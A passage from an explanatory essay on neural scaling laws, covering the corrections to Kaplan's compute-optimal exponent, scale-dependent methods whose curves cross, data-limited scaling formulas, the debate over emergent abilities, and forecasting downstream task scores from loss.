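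The first error was that Kaplan and colleagues left the network's last layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. This layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out matters most for small models. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, the omission understated the size of the smallest by roughly 90% and the largest by roughly 10%.

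A simplified calculation shows how this changes the slope. If depth and width grow in proportion, the other parameters, N, grow as the cube of the width. The last layer grows only in proportion to the width, and so as N^(1/3). Let w be the share of N in the full parameter count.

1. On a log-log plot, the slope of the full count against N is the average of 1 and 1/3, weighted by the shares, which is (1 + 2w)/3.
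2. Suppose the best amount of data, D, is proportional to the full count, as Hoffmann's rule implies. Then D has the same slope against N.
3. Kaplan's compute is 6·N·D, so its slope against N is 1 + (1 + 2w)/3, or (4 + 2w)/3.
4. Turning this around, N appears to grow as C^(3/(4 + 2w)).

The true rule is the same for large and small models, but the apparent exponent is 0.52 for a large model with w = 0.9 and 0.71 for a small one with w = 0.1. The points therefore lie on a concave curve, and a straight line fitted to the small models is too steep. When Porian and colleagues counted the last layer, their measured exponent fell by 0.13, a plausible average for a range of sizes like theirs.

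The next error came from the warm-up, the first steps of training, when developers usually raise the learning rate from a very low value. Kaplan and colleagues used a 3,000-step warm-up for every model, which at their batch size took about 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its training should have ended long before the warm-up did. Small models needed extra data to get past the warm-up, so the best amount of data looked too large at low compute and seemed to grow too slowly as compute increased. The fit therefore attributed too much of the growth in compute to model size.

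Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warm-up tokens as it has parameters. Their last correction was to choose the batch size, learning rate and one optimiser setting separately for each model size. With Kaplan's batch of about 524,000 tokens, the 5-million-parameter model would be adjusted only about 190 times over 100 million tokens, which is probably too few to train it well.

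Hoffmann and colleagues partly attributed Kaplan's result to his fixed learning-rate schedule. But matching the schedule to each run changed the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and Porian and colleagues later reached 0.497 with no decay. Decay lowers the loss substantially for small and large models alike, so it has little effect on which size is best.

The size of each step is less certain than the final result, because a correction's effect may depend on the order in which the corrections are applied. Porian and colleagues also tuned their settings for training at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's rule recommends, which could favour that rule. They acknowledge this possible circularity, but further analysis suggested that it had little effect.

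This case was mainly a mismeasurement. The small models lay off the trend for well-trained models, which made the fitted line too steep. The trend itself did not bend at the scale of Gopher. Much of Kaplan and colleagues' work still holds after the correction. The loss falls predictably with compute, and the best model size follows something close to a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues also agree that developers with a fixed budget should stop training a large model well before it reaches its lowest possible loss.

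### When the lines of two methods cross

Developers often test a new idea on small models and keep it if it lowers the loss. This works if the lines for the old and new methods are parallel, and Hestness and colleagues found parallel lines for several network designs. If the slopes differ, a method that does better on small models can do worse on large ones.

For two losses a₁·x^(−α₁) and a₂·x^(−α₂), the lines cross at

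x = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(α₂ − α₁))

Suppose the old method has an exponent of 0.050, and the new one has an exponent of 0.055 but starts with a loss 2% higher. The lines cross after compute has grown by a factor of 1.02^200, or about 52. In tests covering only the first tenfold increase in compute, the new method would have a higher loss throughout, and the gap would still be 0.8% at the end. At a million times the starting compute, its loss would be about 5% lower, and the old method would need about 2.7 times as much compute to match it.

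Detecting this crossing in advance requires measuring a difference in slope of 0.005, which is as large as the error in many fitted slopes. Developers can therefore miss a real crossing or predict one that exists only because of errors in the fit.

The placement of normalisation layers shows how hard it is to tell these apart. The original transformer had them after each main operation, and in 2018 Baevski and Auli moved them in front to make training more stable. A 2019 study found that the new position worked better in most settings, but not for translation with plenty of data, where the old one did better. Xiong and colleagues largely settled the question only in 2020, by showing theoretically why the new position makes the start of training easier.

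Lourie and colleagues revisited the question by fitting curves to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checking the fits against models of 134 million. The fits had to give each design its own floor to predict that the older one would eventually overtake the newer one (see the previous section).

The predicted crossing may be partly due to insufficient tuning. Lourie and colleagues tried about 510 random configurations of the older design at each of the two smaller sizes, compared with 128 for the newer one, but they still think the older design's fit would improve with more tuning. If its smallest models were poorly tuned, their losses would be too high and the fitted line would be too steep. It would then cross the newer design's line even if the true lines did not cross. Nobody has tested the designs at the sizes where the fitted lines cross, so this is an example of an unreliable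 forecast more than a proven failure.

Some methods are thought to have a real difference in slope. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defines scale-dependent algorithms as ones that help little or do harm at low compute and help more as compute grows. In the article's invented example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, gives the same benefit as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

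If the benefit follows a power law between those points, its exponent is log(4/1.1)/5, or about 0.11, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the benefit by about 1.3. Extending the line to 10¹⁹ FLOP gives a benefit of 0.85, so a developer who tested the method at that scale would find it harmful and might reject it.

Even at 10²⁰ FLOP, the improvement would be hard to see. On Hoffmann's frontier, 10% more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.013 nats, less than the 0.02 nats by which Kaplan and colleagues' runs varied. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a fourfold saving in compute corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 0.03 nats, but it would cut the compute bill by three quarters.

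Estimates of how fast AI methods improve also depend on scale. Davidson considers whether AI systems could keep improving their own software while hardware stays fixed. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. If it trains the new methods with last year's 10²⁵ FLOP instead, they perform as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The second figure is the relevant one if compute stops growing.

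Davidson expects the overestimate to be small if companies measure progress every few months, because compute grows little between measurements. That depends on how companies make the comparison. Davidson can only guess at this and asks them to publish the data. In all these cases, each method's line can be perfectly straight, and the error comes from assuming that an advantage measured at one scale stays the same at another.

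### When the data run out

A line for model size holds only while there is enough data, and a line for data holds only while the model is large enough. Kaplan and colleagues combined the two in one formula:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^α_D

The formula reduces to the line for parameters when D is very large, because the second term vanishes, and to the line for data when N is very large. The table uses the constants of those two lines and holds the data fixed at 23 billion tokens, the size of Kaplan and colleagues' full dataset.

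| Parameters | Loss from the line for parameters | Loss with 23 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.50 | 2.54 |
| 5 billion | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 50 billion | 1.77 | 2.12 |
| 500 billion | 1.48 | 2.10 |

The line for parameters bends between 0.5 and 50 billion and then flattens at about 2.09 nats. This barely shows in the first row, which is within the range of Kaplan and colleagues' models. More data would move the bend, which isn't caused by a minimum loss set by the text itself.

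A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text several times. Neither this formula nor Hoffmann's distinguishes between a new token and a repeated one. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that does. They write D for the number of different training examples and T for the total number the model sees, counting repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

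- L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, about 10.8 nats with Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary.
- a/N^α is the loss from having too small a model.
- b/T^β is the loss from too little training. Repeated examples reduce it just as new ones do.
- c·N^γ/D^δ is the loss from overfitting. It grows with the model and shrinks only when there are more different examples.

When h is small, h/(1 + h) is almost equal to h. If the examples are also plentiful and the model is trained on each only once, the formula becomes Hoffmann's. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀, whereas Hoffmann's formula would give an infinite loss for a model with no data.

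With a fixed set of examples and unlimited training, the second term disappears. Increasing N lowers the first term but raises the third, so there is a best model size. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best N ∝ D^(δ/(α + γ)), and lowest h ∝ D^(−αδ/(α + γ))

For example, with invented exponents of α = γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.6, ten times as many different examples make the best model size ten times larger and halve the lowest h. With no new examples, the loss stays above this higher floor however much compute the developer adds, and models larger than the best size do worse. Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss reached at any point in training, so stopping early does not remove the effect.

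They saw this pattern in networks that recognise handwritten digits. With 60,000 different images, networks with about 250,000 parameters had the lowest loss, and larger networks had higher losses. They ran similar experiments on photographs, simulated fluid flow and short children's stories, and refitted five published sets of language-model runs.

Bryant and Liu's tests also show how far Hoffmann's formula can miss outside the conditions it was designed for. On the runs with the most compute, which they kept out of the fit, its typical error was about 2% for Hoffmann's own data. In their four experiments with repeated examples, it was typically off by a factor of 1.17 to 1.39.

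The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 such tests, including tests on larger datasets, and typically beat the best rival by a factor of 1.5. It has eight constants to Hoffmann's five, but extra constants help less when the test uses held-out runs. One of its two failures was on the children's stories when compute increased. That was the only language experiment Bryant and Liu ran themselves, so the formula still needs more testing on repeated text. The formula allows the loss to fall and then rise as the model grows, but not to fall again, so it cannot describe double descent.

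Here the line does bend, because developers switch from fresh data to repeated data. Hoffmann's formula is still useful when each example is new. When data are expensive, Bryant and Liu's formula favours a smaller dataset and more passes through it. As the price of data falls to zero, their formula approaches Hoffmann's division of compute.

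## Does a straight line in loss predict what a model can do?

Most forecasts described so far were of loss, but people who use a language model care whether it answers questions correctly or writes programs that work. Researchers call these uses downstream tasks and usually score them by the percentage of correct answers. The loss can follow its straight line exactly while such a score jumps, stalls or falls.

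### Why scores often form an S

A rising power law has no upper limit, but a test score can't exceed 100%. If a model scored 20% and its score grew by half with each tenfold increase in compute, the score would pass 100% after four increases. The error rate can fall as a power law for large models, but for small ones it can't rise much above the rate for guessing, which is 75% when each question has four options.

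A curve that levels off at both ends avoids these problems:

score = c + (m − c) / (1 + (C₀/C)^b)

Here c is the score from guessing, m is the ceiling, C₀ is the compute at which the score is halfway between them, and b sets the steepness. This logistic curve looks like a stretched S when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Raising the score from 10% to 90% of the way from c to m takes an 81-fold increase in compute if b = 1, and a 6,561-fold increase if b = 0.5.

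Each end of the S approximately follows a power law. When C is far below C₀, the score's height above chance is close to (m − c)·(C/C₀)^b. When C is far above C₀, the score's distance below the ceiling is close to (m − c)·(C₀/C)^b. Within those ranges, each of these distances would be nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, but the score itself is not.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from small models' scores. Suppose two tests give no credit for guessing and both have b = 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 90% and C₀ = 1,000, while the other has a ceiling of 50% and C₀ = 309. At C = 1 the scores are 2.8% and 2.7%, and at C = 10 they are 8.2% and 7.6%. With 1,000 questions, a score of 8% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is too large to tell the curves apart. At C = 100,000, however, the scores are 82% and 47%.

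### A ten-token answer

Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, which can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the loss ℓ on each one halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which is a power law with exponent −0.301. The model gives each correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ). If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance that all ten are right is e^(−10ℓ).

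| Compute | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 0.2 |

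On a test of 100 such questions, the two smallest models would very probably score zero. A researcher who had tested only those two would have no reason to expect a score of 37% at a compute of 10,000, even though the chance of getting a single token right rises steadily with compute.

The negative natural logarithm of the chance of getting the whole answer right is 10ℓ, which is 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 going down the table. These values lie on a straight line on a log-log plot, with the same slope as the loss.

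A longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. Multiplying ℓ by ten has the same effect as dividing compute by 10^(1/0.301), or about 2,100. The curve for a one-token answer has the same shape as the curve for a ten-token answer, but it rises at about 2,100 times less compute. The ability to give correct long answers seems to appear suddenly because researchers have tested models on the long flat stretch before the rise.

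### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not predict it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ FLOP.

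One of their examples shows how a flat line can mislead. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault. Chinchilla also failed. PaLM, a later Google model of broadly the same design, scored clearly above chance after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

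Wei and colleagues noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling as small models got larger, even though their scores hadn't improved. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. The loss also didn't indicate when the score would rise.

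Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric creates the jump. They used the calculation in the table above, which assumes that loss follows a power law and that errors are independent. They acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but their curves resembled the published ones.

They tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. But when they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right. Those models' accuracy had looked like zero because the original tests had too few questions to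 measure it.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Other researchers had already marked the apparent jumps by hand. More than 92% of them occurred under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. LaMDA's jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

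The arithmetic result is convincing, since only the scoring changed. The jump still matters to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A developer who forecasts the smooth metric also has to convert that forecast into the chance of a fully correct answer.

### Irregularities that remain under better metrics

Some jumps remain even when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics in each language, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise.

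Du and colleagues rescored the two exam tests by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which changes continuously. That probability also began to rise only once the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score fell earlier, but they point out that it can fall without any real improvement on the task. The threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to their text and vocabulary.

On multiple-choice tests, a model's answer also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options, a complication that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model answers correctly because it gives the correct option a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%. If a larger model gives the correct option 6% but one wrong option 8%, it answers incorrectly, even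 though its loss on the correct option is 1.1 nats lower.

The researchers measured how closely the result for each question followed compute, across five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the available options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Switching to accuracy lowered it again, and using the Brier score did not restore the predictability. These results are for single questions, and averaging over a whole test smooths out some of the fluctuation.

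Chance during training is another source of jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers longer than any in the training data. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to succeed.

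The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, each time continuing training on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some runs scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Resetting two layers is only a substitute for training 80 models from scratch, which would have taken far more computation.

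In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten complete training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The runs that succeeded did so at different points in training, but larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the correct token rose abruptly between consecutive saved copies of the model.

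They traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses at each position. When they took the attention patterns of 16 heads from a version of the model saved just after the jump and inserted them into the version saved just before it, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. This is causal evidence that those patterns were what the model had been missing, at least in models of up to 410 million parameters. It also fits Michaud and colleagues' suggestion that a smooth loss curve can result from averaging over many skills that a network learns suddenly.

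A forecast for a skill of this kind has to include the probability that a run learns it. With only one run per size, a forecaster can't estimate that probability.

### Forecasting scores from small models

Developers have still made some accurate forecasts. Besides forecasting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted its results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate for a problem is the share of attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI fitted

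−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This is the same transformation that straightened the ten-token example, averaged over problems.

OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

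The method works only on problems that small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It therefore leaves out the hardest problems, where a new ability would be most surprising. Averaging the logarithms also gives a different result from averaging the pass rates. If a model passes one problem 1% of the time and another 81% of the time, its average pass rate is 41%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a rate of 9%. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On the Hindsight Neglect task, scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

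Another approach predicts performance in two steps, with the loss as the intermediate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, attribute it to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), among others.

1. Predict the loss on the task from compute.
2. Predict the score from that loss.

The first step can use small models whose scores are still at chance, since their loss on the correct answers may already be falling. The second needs at least some models that have begun to succeed. Errors in the first step carry over into the second. In the ten-token example, the forecast loss of 0.1 nats gives a predicted score of 37%, but if that loss could be off by 20% either way, the actual score could be anywhere from 30% to 45%.

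The second step is justified if models with equal losses have equal abilities. Du and colleagues found this on their 12 tests for models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on a broader result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that the relationship holds across changes in model size, training settings, network design and even how text is split into tokens, provided that the training data stay the same. If two designs reach the same loss, a developer can then expect similar abilities from both, without knowing in advance what those abilities are. The relationship is probably looser for a single skill in a small model, given how much the runs of Baherwani and colleagues varied.

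Changing the data can make loss a poor predictor of what a model can do. In a 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured every model's loss on C4 text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

They also classified 46 tasks from an earlier study by how the score changed with the loss. On only 18 tasks (39%), the score improved smoothly along a simple curve that becomes a straight line after a transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

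This 39% is the share of tasks that fit one kind of formula, not the success rate of forecasts. A task that follows an S-curve counts among the 28 that don't fit. The classification also depends on the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one set of models but scaled cleanly in another, where the questions had a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend when the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Researchers who average scores over dozens of tests have reported clearer trends, but an average can't show which ability will appear next.

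In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the formula with a neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores.

| Measure | Neural predictor | Logistic curve |
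|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted accuracy | 1.99 points | 3.56 points |
| How often it picks the better of two runs | 76.6% | 63.7% |

Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve an advantage in this comparison by supplying it with the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using the early scores and a flexible predictor, and the rest came from the token probabilities. The predictor's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since the range meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

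The predictor remained more accurate than the logistic curve for models of up to 12 billion parameters, although it was trained only on runs of models with up to one billion. But it needs data from the first fifth of the run it is predicting, so a developer can use it to decide whether to stop a disappointing run early, but not whether to start one. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and the results may differ for tasks in which a model writes freely.

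### S-curves for finished models and reinforcement learning

Developers train a model further after pretraining, so a finished model's score depends on more than pretraining loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models on six tests. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of finished models exceed, and they fitted S-curves to those scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard mathematics problems and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

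Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics, new models kept exceeding the old curve. The checks covered only compute levels common to both periods, so they test the curves' stability over time and don't show that the curves extend to larger models. The S-curve's average error in coverage was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

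Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the relationship between success rate and the compute used for reinforcement learning, which is measured separately from other training compute. The success rate at the end of training is bounded like any other score, so a power law would again be the wrong shape for the whole range.

When performance follows an S-curve, developers have to compare training methods by their ceilings as well as their early progress. Suppose one method has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of it at 100 units of compute, while another has a ceiling of 80% and reaches half of it at 1,000. If both start from zero with b = 1, the first method scores 30% at 100 units and the second scores 7%. At 10,000 units, the first scores 59% and the second 73%. A developer who relied on a short trial would therefore choose the method with the lower ceiling. As in the earlier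 example, developers can estimate the ceiling only after the curve has begun to level off.

### How much is a small fall in loss worth?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* that the lines for loss show very poor returns on compute, since halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The opposing view is that a small fall in loss can bring a large change in ability, especially when loss is near its floor.

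Arithmetic supports the opposing view. On Hoffmann's frontier, going from Gopher's compute to ten times as much lowers the loss by 0.07 nats, which is only 4% of the total loss but 30% of the reducible loss.

Average loss also hides improvements in rare skills. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and learning the skill raises the probability a model gives the correct token from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. Kaplan and colleagues found that the losses of two runs of the same model can differ by several times that amount.

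Long tasks magnify small gains too. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%. The threshold that Du and colleagues found is direct evidence from language models. The models' exam scores began to improve only once loss fell below about 2.2 nats.

A given fall in loss may not be valuable. The same 0.0045 nats could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation. Gains in ability also slow again near the maximum score. In the ten-token table, raising compute from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 23 points to the score, while going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 adds 17 points and takes a hundred times as much extra compute.

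Ord is right about how much compute it takes to lower the loss, but the loss measures only how well a model predicts. Only tests of particular tasks can show what better prediction enables a model to do. The compute needed for a given ability can also change. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best mathematics scores kept rising among models with the same pretraining compute, which a line of loss against compute would not have predicted.
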